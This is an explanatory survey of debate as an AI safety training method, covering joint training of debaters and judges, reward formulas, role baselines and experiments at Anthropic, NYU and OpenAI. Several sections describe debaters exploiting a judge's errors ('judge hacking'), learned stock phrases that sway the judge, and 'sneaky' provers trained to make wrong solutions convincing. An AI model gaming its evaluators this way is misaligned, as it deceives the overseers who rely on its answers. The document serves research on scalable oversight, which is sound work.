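# Training AI debaters and their judge together with multi-agent reinforcement learning

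## Debate as a training method, and why the judge is trained too

In AI safety research, debate is a method for training models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, and both learn from rewards based on the judge's verdict. The judge can be a person or another model, often a weaker one. Most experiments train only the debaters and keep the judge fixed. A few train the judge in the same run, so the debaters and the judge all learn while interacting with one another. Researchers call this multi-agent reinforcement learning, and it brings difficulties that training a single model does not.

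### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A person can demonstrate some tasks for a machine learning system to imitate. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. For still others, a person can't judge the result because its flaws are too subtle. In these cases, they proposed having a second model look for the flaws. Its objections may have flaws too, so the first model gets to reply.

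In a debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge is told, roughly, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The paper uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The two have followed one line of objection and reply down to a claim the judge can assess, without listing every fact about beaches and climates. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway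 through, she would have lost, because the switch concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

The proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on the claim that, in debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory, in which an algorithm that can do only a modest amount of work ("polynomial time") replaces the human judge. Judging single answers directly, this algorithm can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. A debate between perfect players lets it settle everything in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger. For example, suppose Alice claims a total for the primes below some huge number, and also a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for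 at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range this way until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues warn that real models will not come close to this theoretical limit.

### Reward, self-play and equilibrium

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model produces something and receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In a policy gradient method, the adjustment after one argument points in the direction

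(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes argument y given x, the debate so far. The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make y more likely. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of several attempts at the same turn. Training makes an argument more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Whether the argument is true can affect the update only through r, which comes from the judge.

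Suppose the judge reads the vacation debate and assigns a probability of 0.7 to Bali. Bob's reward is 0.7 and Alice's is 0.3. If Bob's attempts average 0.5, his line about expedited passports has earned 0.2 more than usual, so he will use it more often. The game is zero-sum in the sense that one side's gain is the other's loss. The rewards add up to one, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this does not affect the equilibria.

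In practice, Alice and Bob are often the same model given two different prompts. This is self-play, in which a model trains against itself or against another model that is learning at the same time. Irving and colleagues liked self-play because it provides a built-in curriculum, in which a beginner starts against another beginner and each side's task gets harder as the other improves. Self-play had already produced very strong players of Go and chess.

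An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the vacation debate consisted only of the two opening answers, and the judge could correctly rank any two destinations, Bob could win by naming a better destination whenever Alice named anything but the best one. At equilibrium, Alice would therefore name the best destination, and the user would get that answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formalizes this kind of argument. The first player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. For questions that the paper's protocols can decide, the player with the correct answer has a strategy that gives it the larger expected payoff.

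Their verifier, however, follows a fixed procedure. If the vacation judge is biased toward warm places, Alice's safe opening is the warmest destination, however bad the trip, and that is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium the debaters reach depends on the judge, so changing the judge can change it. The proposal therefore requires training to converge to an equilibrium in which both sides try to help the user, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues, 2018) pointed out.

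### The other meaning of "debate"

Much of the literature on language models uses "debate" in a different sense. In *ACC-Debate* (2024), "multi-agent debate" means that several models discuss a problem for a few rounds to reach a better answer. Most such systems use already trained models and rely on whatever cooperative habits they have. Some researchers do train models for these discussions. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a single model learns both to solve problems and to weigh differing solutions, but the reward for its solutions is +1 or −1 depending on whether the final answer is correct. Debaters can't persuade an answer key, so this method avoids the problem of fallible judges, but it is of little use where no answer key exists.

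The 2018 proposal uses debate to train the model. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without a debate. The hope is that a model that has learned to expect an opponent will give answers that could withstand one. Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems with a frozen judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, the judge got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training went on. When a critic argued the other side, the judge's performance held up for much longer.

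### What a fixed judge costs, and what a learning one costs

A frozen judge, one whose weights do not change while the debaters train, keeps the same weaknesses throughout training. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to guess handwritten digits from only six visible pixels, then held it fixed. It guessed right 59.4% of the time on random pixels. When two players, one honest and one lying, each declared a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. The liar's wins clustered on 8 and 9, because this judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. These players used a search algorithm and learned nothing from game to game. Reinforcement learning also rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's errors, and debaters that learn will keep using an error once they have found it.

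Winning this way is judge hacking. Based on their runs with a frozen language-model judge, Kenton and colleagues think it happens by default unless something restricts the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

A judge that learns could correct itself. Suppose the vacation judge overrates warm places. If the judge is frozen, the debaters learn to talk about beaches and keep doing it. If it trains on many debates whose right answers the experimenters know, it can learn that talk of beaches is a poor guide to who is right, and the debaters then gain nothing from it. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar when their debaters picked up a stock phrase that the judge favored. According to the discussion under Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress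 Update* (2023), training the judge in parallel fixed the problem.

But correcting the judge disrupts the debaters' training, because their reward depends on the judge's weights. Each update to the judge changes the reward for the same argument. An argument that earned Bob 0.7 at step 100 may earn him 0.4 at step 200, and the habits he learned from the old rewards no longer suit the updated judge. The judge has a similar problem, because it learned from arguments that the debaters may have since stopped using.

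The judge also needs ground-truth labels, the known correct answers from which it learns. Nobody has a known correct answer for the best vacation, so to discover that beach talk misleads, the judge needs other questions whose answers are already known. Irving and colleagues rejected joint training for their digit experiment because it would assume knowledge of the truth at game time, which they hoped to do without. Kenton and colleagues kept labels out of their main debate runs for a similar reason, arguing that if the labels existed, one would train on them directly instead of using a judge.

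This objection is strong when the judge trains on the same questions one wants answered. It is weaker if judging is a general skill that a model could learn on questions with known answers and then apply to other questions. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training debaters and judge together on labelled tasks, then freezing the judge and training only the debater on a task the judge has never seen. The experimenters would also have labels for the new task, but would use them only to check the verdicts. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same research, called this kind of transfer "a big open question", and much of the case for training the judge depends on whether it works.

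The judge can be trained to predict people's verdicts instead of ground-truth labels. Irving and colleagues suggested this to save human time, with people judging some of the debates and the trained judge handling the rest. Such a judge will tend to reproduce the mistakes of the people it imitates. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better than repeated updates to a reward model as systems grow more capable, because debate uses the trained model's own abilities to help the judge. They did not run that comparison, and a developer could do both.

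### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a frozen judge, an existing model that the experimenters prompt but do not train. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model than the one they trained to debate. Training debaters this way needs no labels, so it suits the questions that debate is meant for.

A judge trained beforehand is also frozen while the debaters train. The digit judge of 2018 was trained this way, as was the judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that his group trained its judge first because the AI judge in earlier work had believed a model arguing without an opponent about 90% of the time. The group trained the judge to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it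 is right, and fine-tuned a Llama model to debate. This method needs labels only before the debaters' training run, but its weakness is that the judge was trained only on the debaters as they were at the start.

Training in alternation lets the judge catch up with the debaters. The debaters stay fixed while the judge learns from their latest debates, then the judge stays fixed while the debaters train against it, and so on, so each side always learns against a fixed target. However, the debaters can exploit the current judge until it is next trained, and the method needs labels throughout training.

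In the fourth arrangement, the debaters and judge all learn at once from the same stream of debates. The lag shrinks to almost nothing, but each player has to learn while the others are changing. Only these last two arrangements count as joint training, and they are hard to separate because alternation with very short phases comes close to simultaneous learning. Bowman described Anthropic's 2023 experiment as "kind of in alternating iterations", while the code that Radhakrishnan published has both kinds of update in a single loop.

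### The Anthropic–NYU agenda

The fullest statement of the case for training everyone at once is a working draft by Bowman and Tamera Lanham, which grew out of work at Anthropic and New York University. Radhakrishnan's update gives its six defining features:

- Two debaters, generally two copies of one language model, argue for assigned sides of a question with two possible answers, usually before a human judge.
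- Nobody prescribes the form of the debate; its norms emerge as the debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which norms help it to be accurate.
- The judge weighs the whole argument, in one continuous transcript, and does not have to rule on a single decisive point.
- Experimenters train the judge extensively, with a fixed population of debaters, on questions to which they know the answers.
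- The debaters learn by self-play, at the same time as the judge, through multi-agent reinforcement learning.
- A debate may end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case.

A fixed population of debaters is hard to reconcile with debaters that train alongside the judge. The set of debaters may stay the same while their weights change, but the summary doesn't make this clear. Radhakrishnan asks readers not to treat the draft, then about nine months old, as a precise specification.

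The agenda differs considerably from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, who let debaters choose their answers and counted it as a strength that no one has to lie. Under the agenda, one of the two debaters usually has to defend a false answer. The safeguards are the opponent, evidence that the judge can check (such as quotations or code that runs), and the judge's freedom to withhold a verdict. Bowman explained this freedom in terms of the reward. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. A judge that finds one side clearer and more responsive, but still not convincing, can stay at 50–50. Bowman was content for many debates to end that way, provided that the judge is right when it does decide.

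In a New York University study, people played all the roles, so no models were trained. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters had read. With months of practice, the judges reached about 84% accuracy, but they still confidently chose the wrong answer on some 6 or 7% of the questions. Bowman wondered whether human judges have blind spots that no amount of feedback removes, and he thought the existing evidence on this was thin.

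## Choosing the debate rules and the debaters' rewards

Before training starts, experimenters have to decide what the judge will read and how its verdict determines each debater's reward. They also choose which answer each debater defends, when each one speaks, and whether the debaters are one model or two. Little of the evidence on these choices comes from joint training. Of the experiments below, only Anthropic's 2023 run updated a judge alongside the debaters. The rest kept the judge frozen, trained no models, or trained models on tasks without a debate.

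### Assigned sides or a free answer

The simplest rule assigns each debater a side. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a run with this rule on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Radhakrishnan kept two choices per question, the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and had the same model argue for both. The debater could read the passage, but the judge couldn't. A program checked the debater's quotations against the passage and marked each as verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only the verified ones.

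Assigning each debater an answer to defend guarantees that they disagree. It also helps in training the judge, because exactly one debater is right in every debate and the experimenters know which. But half the training then rewards a model for making a false answer persuasive. Someone also has to supply the false answer, which is easy for a multiple-choice test but hard for an open request such as planning a vacation. And the debater never learns to produce its own answers, although users usually want only the answer.

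In a proposer–critic debate, the proposer writes its own answer and the critic responds to it, so training can improve the answers. Letting both debaters propose an answer would be closer to the 2018 proposal, but in practice two copies of one model often reach the same answer and then argue about trivia.

Debate rules can either allow the critic to agree with the proposer or forbid it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) allowed it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of existing models without further training, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. For comparison, the judge also evaluated answers after hearing only the proposer's defense. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the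 other two. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are a small basis for a rule.

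Even if the rules allow a critic to agree with a solution, rewarding it when the judge rejects the solution effectively assigns it the opposing side. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with a frozen judge, using two different prompts. One told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Under both prompts, the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, and it learned the same adversarial, nitpicking habits.

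An alternative is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this using ground-truth labels, a frozen proposer and a frozen judge, and the critic improved only slowly. It did much better when they rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, so it could evidently identify many of the wrong ones. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Joint training already needs labels for the judge, so rewarding the critic for correct verdicts would require no new ones. A judge that learns might also be easier to persuade of the truth, but the experiment couldn't test this because its judge was frozen.

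### Who speaks when

In Anthropic's run, each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore asked only for opening statements that addressed the most obvious objections in advance.

Simultaneous statements are easy to train on, since each is one response to one prompt, and neither debater gets the last word. But Bob can't answer an argument he hasn't seen. If Alice warns that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the judge will hear about expedited service only if Bob happened to think of it. This makes the debate a game of imperfect information, where good play can require choosing at random among several arguments, as in rock-paper-scissors.

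With sequential turns, the critic reads the solution and can point to the faulty line. The 2018 argument for debate depends on replies like this. However, the last speaker can make a claim that nobody will answer. As a compromise, Elasky and colleagues had the critic read the proposer's answer first, and then had both debaters speak at the same time in each round, seeing only the earlier rounds.

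Sequential debates can stop after the critique or let the proposer reply. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge did about as well as before, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. However, their models had not been trained to debate. During training, a rebuttal can also affect what the critic learns, because the critic gets less reward for a bogus objection if the proposer has a chance to expose it.

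Kenton and colleagues trained with a rebuttal, but it brought no advantage with their usual frozen judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with a critique and a rebuttal, less long with a critique alone, and for the shortest time with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer trained against the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone. However, the rebuttals were unpleasant to read, full of bold type, capitals and accusations.

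A rebuttal therefore seems worth the extra turn when the judge is weak. The judge's strength changes during joint training, so a rebuttal that helps early in a run may add little later.

### One model or two

Radhakrishnan trained one model to play both debaters, as did Kenton and colleagues. This saves memory, but it trains the same weights toward opposed aims, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. They reduced the learning rate, the size of each training step, to a quarter of its single-player value to keep the debate runs stable.

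Separate weights would avoid the interference but would reportedly double the memory needed. Two models can also specialize, differ in size, learn at different rates, or be frozen in turn. With one model, the experimenters can't slow the critic's learning without also slowing the proposer's. Training two separate debaters together with a judge would mean three models learning at once, unless the judge shares weights with one of the debaters. None of the debate experiments here directly compares shared with separate weights, so the choice depends mostly on memory.

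### From the verdict to a number

Anthropic's run read the reward directly from the judge's scores. Before a language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word), it gives every candidate a score called a logit. If the judge gives the tokens "A" and "B" the logits *z*_A and *z*_B, the debaters' rewards are

r_A = z_A − z_B  and  r_B = z_B − z_A

If the judge's logits are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, debater A earns the difference, +0.8, and debater B earns −0.8. Radhakrishnan at first added a score from a preference model, which is trained to predict which texts people prefer, but further runs without it gave similar results.

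The difference in logits is the logarithm of the odds, so a lead of 0.8 means that the judge considers A about 69% likely. Rewards based on this difference have no upper limit. A debater earns 0.4 for moving the judge from 50% to 60% and 2.3 for moving it from 99% to 99.9%, so the largest rewards can go to making an already convinced judge more certain. In joint training, the judge's logits may also spread out as it learns, and the same argument would then earn a bigger reward without being any better.

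Kenton and colleagues counted votes instead. They asked the frozen judge for its verdict *n* times, and if *k* of the votes favored the proposer, the rewards were

r_proposer = k/n  and  r_critic = 1 − k/n

They used eight votes, so a proposer that wins six earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Votes keep the rewards between 0 and 1 and let the judge reason in writing before each verdict. But the judge has to read every debate eight times, and the result is still noisy. If a judge would favor the proposer 75% of the time in the long run, the share from eight votes will typically be off by about 0.15.

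Debaters' rewards can also include penalties. Kenton and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to the number of words by which a critique or rebuttal exceeded its limit. If a response lacked a properly marked section of private reasoning, they replaced its whole reward with −1. With such penalties, the debate is no longer zero-sum, because when Bob writes too much, he loses reward but Alice doesn't gain any.

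### Rewarding both for the same result

Opposed rewards reward the critic for finding real flaws, but also for inventing flaws that the judge believes. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried shared goals instead. Its method, WaltzRL, trains two models to cooperate on safe answers. A conversation agent answers a user's request, and a feedback agent checks whether the answer is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. If so, the feedback agent writes advice for a revision. Both agents started as copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but each had its own weights.

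A language-model judge, which the experiment did not train, labels each answer. The conversation agent earns 1 if its answer is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent earns the improvement that its advice brings about:

D = R(revised answer) − R(original answer)

Advice that repairs a bad answer earns +1, advice that spoils a good one earns −1, and advice that changes nothing earns 0. The feedback agent's full reward is

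R_f = α·D·L + λ·L + γ·F

where *L* is 1 if the agent's own diagnosis of the answer matches the judge's, *F* is 1 if its output has the right format, and α, λ and γ are weights that the experimenters set. Because *D* is multiplied by *L*, the agent gets no credit for an improvement if its diagnosis was wrong. When Zhang and colleagues dropped *L* from the formula, the agent's diagnoses became less accurate.

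Training had two stages. In the first, only the feedback agent learned, while the conversation agent stayed frozen. In the second, both learned at every step, with λ set to zero. Most answers were already fine by then, so a separate reward for correct diagnoses would have taught the feedback agent to report that nothing was wrong.

On a test of adversarial requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% before training to 4.6%. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training both agents worked better than training only the feedback agent. When Zhang and colleagues kept the conversation agent frozen throughout, refusals averaged 14.2% instead of 7.6%, and unsafe answers averaged 5.1% instead of 3.7%. Rewarding the feedback agent for improvement also reduced unsafe answers. When it instead earned the revised answer's score, which rewards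 it even if the original was already good, the average share of unsafe answers more than doubled to 8.4%, though refusals fell slightly to 6.7%.

This is useful evidence for debate because the feedback agent's reward depends on another model that is still learning, just as a debater's reward does when the judge learns. Starting training with a frozen partner could work in debate too. But the feedback agent never addresses the judge, which labels the conversation agent's answers. If cooperating debaters addressed the judge directly and were both rewarded for its approval, both would gain by fooling it, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

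### A separate baseline for each role

An argument's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline. When proposer and critic share a training batch, the average of all their rewards is a poor baseline if one role usually wins.

Suppose proposers earn an average reward of 0.1 and critics 0.9, so the pooled average, used as the baseline, is 0.5. A proposal that convinces three judges in ten earns 0.3, which is well above the proposers' average but below the baseline, so training makes it less likely. The opposing critique earns 0.7, which is below the critics' average but above the baseline, so training makes it more likely.

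| Turn | Reward | Advantage over the pooled average (0.5) | Advantage over the role's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong proposal | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Weak proposal | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Strong critique | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Weak critique | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

With a separate baseline for each role, the signs are correct. The pooled baseline adds noise to the update. Its constant error would cancel in an average over everything the model might have written, but a real batch contains only a few attempts.

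Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out how large that noise can get. They studied GRPO, a common training method that samples several attempts at a task, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If a role's rewards have average μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, and the pooled rewards have average μ and standard deviation σ, then the typical squared size of that role's gradient is multiplied by roughly

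(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

Normalizing each role by its own average and standard deviation makes this factor 1.

In the example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each role, the formula gives a factor of 1 for both proposer and critic if they speak equally often, so the updates are no larger than they should be. But about 94% of the average squared advantage reflects only which role was speaking, and 6% reflects how well it did. If the proposer also writes a rebuttal, it has two thirds of the turns and the pooled average falls to 0.37. The factor becomes about 1.9 for the critic and 0.5 for the proposer, so the critic, which is already winning, also gets the larger updates.

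Feng and colleagues trained teams of cooperating agents, some with shared weights and some without, but their experiments included no debate and no learning judge. Compared with pooled GRPO, separate normalization raised average accuracy by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search tasks, and largely removed spikes in gradient size.

Evidence from competitive self-play comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*. They trained a single language model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a trading game, in which the rules decide who wins. For each game *G* and role *p*, they kept a running average *b* of past rewards and subtracted it from each new reward *R*:

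b(G,p) ← 0.95·b(G,p) + 0.05·R

A = R − b(G,p)

Role-conditioned advantage estimation keeps a separate average reward for each role. Roles need their own averages even in simple games like tic-tac-toe, where moving first is an advantage. By the end of one training run, the first player was winning about 62% of the self-play games.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model without any baseline. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters until it was making moves with no explanation. They used mathematics tests to see whether skills learned in the games carried over, and the model's score dropped from 35% to 12% around step 150. Its gradients fluctuated and then fell to nearly zero. With role-conditioned advantages, the model kept reasoning at length and its gradients stayed steady.

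This compares separate baselines with no baseline, not with a pooled one. The last two are almost equivalent in a zero-sum game, because one player's +1 is the other's −1, so the two roles' rewards average to zero and subtracting that average changes nothing. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of pooling in debate, although these games have neither a judge nor free-form arguments.

### Sampling debates with several turns

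The straightforward way to collect several attempts at each turn is to run several complete debates on each question, then compare proposers with proposers and critics with critics. But the critics are then responding to different proposals. If three of Alice's eight answers are plainly wrong, the critics that face those three will probably win, even with mediocre critiques.

Kenton and colleagues deal with this using a method they call "prefix-then-diverge". For each question, they pick one turn of the debate at random. The model plays the earlier turns once, then writes several alternative responses at the chosen turn. Each response continues this shared opening as a separate debate until the judge gives a verdict. Only the alternatives at the chosen turn contribute to the update. If that turn is the critique, all of Bob's attempts attack the same answer from Alice, so the differences in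 their rewards depend more on the critiques.

The cleaner comparison yields fewer training examples from the same amount of generated text. When the model writes eight alternative proposals, it also writes a critique of each, but it learns only from the proposals. Eight complete debates would contain as many texts and train both roles. In a debate with just a proposal and a critique, about half of the batch trains the proposer's answers. Kenton and colleagues attribute their debate runs' slower rise to peak accuracy, compared with the run without a critic, to this and to the lower learning rate.

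Zhang and colleagues also pick turns at random. For each conversation, they randomly choose whether to train the conversation agent on its first answer or its final revision. Mixing the two worked better than always using one, since the agent has to learn to answer well and to make good use of advice.

A 2026 training run on competition mathematics gives a rough idea of the computation needed to sample complete debates. The debaters were one Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and the judge was a frozen Llama model with 8 billion. Each training step used 64 questions with 8 debates per question, or 512 debates. Each debate gave one training example for the proposer and one for the critic, or 1,024 in total. The experimenters computed advantages within 128 groups, one for each role on each question.

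A debate consisted of a proposal, a critique, a rebuttal and a closing statement from the critic, with private reasoning before the proposal and before the critique. Each of these six texts could be up to 768 tokens long, so the debaters wrote about 4,500 tokens per debate, and they read about 10,000. Each training step involved reading roughly 5 million tokens, writing 2 million and processing 4 million for the weight update. The experimenters estimated that this would cost about $2.50 per step at the prices of the time, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Comparing four sets of rules with three runs each would therefore cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. The estimate covers only the debaters' tokens, so training the judge in the same run would add to the cost.

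## Training the judge alongside the debaters

Besides the debate rules and rewards, joint training needs an update that uses the correct answer to improve the judge. In the pseudo-code from Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, this update runs in the same loop that trains the debaters.

### One training step

Each pass through the loop handles one debate:

1. The program draws a question with a known correct answer and decides at random whether the judge will learn from this debate.
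2. The debater model writes one argument for answer A and another for answer B.
3. The judge reads the question, the two answers and the two arguments, and produces its logits for the tokens "A" and "B".
4. Each argument earns its side's lead in logits as a reward, and the program stores both arguments as training examples for the debater.
5. If the judge is due to learn from this debate, the program also stores the transcript, together with the correct answer, as a training example for the judge.

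The debater then trains with reinforcement learning. Radhakrishnan used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the model's output probabilities. The judge trains with supervised learning, a simpler method that takes transcripts labeled with the right verdict and makes those verdicts more probable.

The quantity that the judge's training tries to reduce is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer:

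L = −log p(correct answer)

In the debate where the judge's logits were 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the judge gives A a 69% probability of being correct, so its loss is 0.37 if A is correct and 1.17 if B is. A judge that always answered 50–50 would have a loss of 0.69, so this judge does worse than that if B is correct.

The loss also determines how strong the correction is: its strength equals the probability the judge gave to the wrong answer. The judge gave A 69%, so training pushes A's lead up with a strength of 0.31 if A is correct, and down with a strength of 0.69 if B is correct. The correction is therefore more than twice as strong if the judge's verdict was wrong.

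The debaters' rewards don't depend on which answer is correct, so debater A earns +0.8 either way. Suppose B is correct. The debater's update makes A's misleading argument more likely, while the judge's update makes it less effective. If the judge's update shrinks A's lead from 0.8 to 0.5, the same two arguments will earn A only 0.5 next time. The ground-truth label influences the debater only through the change in the judge's weights.

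The published pseudo-code does not set the fraction of debates used to train the judge. If the fraction is one quarter, a hundred debates would give the debater 200 training examples and the judge about 25. If it is zero, the judge is frozen. Adjusting the fraction is one way to control how fast the judge changes compared with the debaters, which affects whether training is stable.

Supervised learning works here because the judge outputs only a single token. If the judge also had to explain its ruling or question the debaters, the verdict label wouldn't show it what to write. In that case, Radhakrishnan suggests training the judge with reinforcement learning too. The judge would generate text freely and receive a reward for a correct verdict.

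### The 2023 experiment at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan ran this loop on the two-choice QuALITY questions. The judge could not see the passage, and neither debater could see the other's argument. The debater and the judge both started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Radhakrishnan trained them on 1,586 questions and kept a random 500 for validation.

Before any reinforcement learning, Radhakrishnan checked that the debater could argue sensibly for both answers and that the judge could tell stronger arguments from weaker ones. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N arguments for its side and keeps the one that convinces the judge most. Debaters with a larger N had higher Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses. This result is mainly a sanity check, because the judge that selected the arguments also decided the debates. Reinforcement learning raised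 the ratings further, and its gains added to those from best-of-N sampling. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them, and judged that the trained debater was finding better evidence for its side.

To see whether the judge was learning from the debates, Radhakrishnan also trained a blind judge on the same questions and labels. This judge was given only the question and the two answers.

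| Training step | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy of the blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge stayed near 67% because it could only memorize answers to the training questions, which didn't help it on new ones. The other judge's gain of 4.6 points must therefore come from reading debates better. Each figure in the judge's column averages over the same range of debaters, from weak to strong, so better debaters can't explain the gain. On 500 questions, chance alone typically moves an accuracy figure by about 2 points, so the rise between steps 0 and 25 may be due to chance, but the rise over the whole run is less likely to be.

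If debate works as its proponents hope, a judge should become more accurate as both debaters improve. Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings and found no strong trend, perhaps because the models of the time were not capable enough. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found that accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, with a judge that stayed frozen while the debaters learned.

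Radhakrishnan also matched debaters of unequal strength. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger debater was defending the right answer. This mattered less for the judge from step 50 than for the earlier judges, so training had made the judge somewhat harder to mislead, though it could still improve a lot.

The stock phrase from the earlier runs suggests how this could happen. When defending the wrong answer, the debater began conceding that the right one might look correct at first glance. This stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too. If a phrase always accompanies wrong answers, a judge that learns from the labels can learn to treat it as a sign that the answer is wrong. Radhakrishnan published no measurements of this effect.

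The experiment shows that a judge can learn while its debaters train, but does not show that training them together is necessary. Radhakrishnan did not compare this judge with one trained afterwards on debates saved from the same run, which might have done as well. Fifty steps are also too few to show whether the debater would eventually have found new ways to fool the judge.

### Alternating rounds

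In Anthropic's loop, the debater and the judge could both change at every step. Experimenters who instead alternate between training the two also have to choose how long each phase lasts, whose outputs the judge trains on, and whether the judge continues from its latest weights or restarts from its original ones.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, restarted training in every round. They wanted to make a model's mathematics easier for people to check. In a prover–verifier game, a prover writes a solution to a problem and a verifier, which corresponds to the judge, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The researchers had one model play both a helpful prover, which tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover, which tries to write wrong solutions that convince it.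 The verifier reads one solution at a time, so unlike in a debate, no opponent points out the errors.

Kirchner and colleagues split their grade-school problems into two halves, one for the provers and one for the verifier. Each round begins with the verifier. It starts from its original weights and trains on solutions by the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Every earlier round contributes an equal share, with as many correct solutions as wrong ones, and the total amount of training stays the same. The verifier gives each solution a score *V*, and for each pair of a correct and a wrong solution its loss is

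L = −log σ(V_correct − V_wrong)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A small extra term keeps the scores close to zero. If the correct solution scores 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4, the loss is 0.37, as it was for the debate judge. The formulas are the same, but a debate judge compares two arguments side by side, whereas this verifier scores each solution separately.

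Next, the prover starts from its original weights and trains against the new verifier by PPO. A small KL penalty limits how far its output probabilities move from the original model's. Of the several rewards Kirchner and colleagues tried, the most successful gives −1 to a solution that scores no better than the average of its batch. A solution that beats the average by *V*′ gets +*V*′ if its correctness suits the prover's role and −*V*′ if it doesn't. This penalizes a helpful prover for a convincing wrong answer, whereas a debater's reward depends only on the judge.

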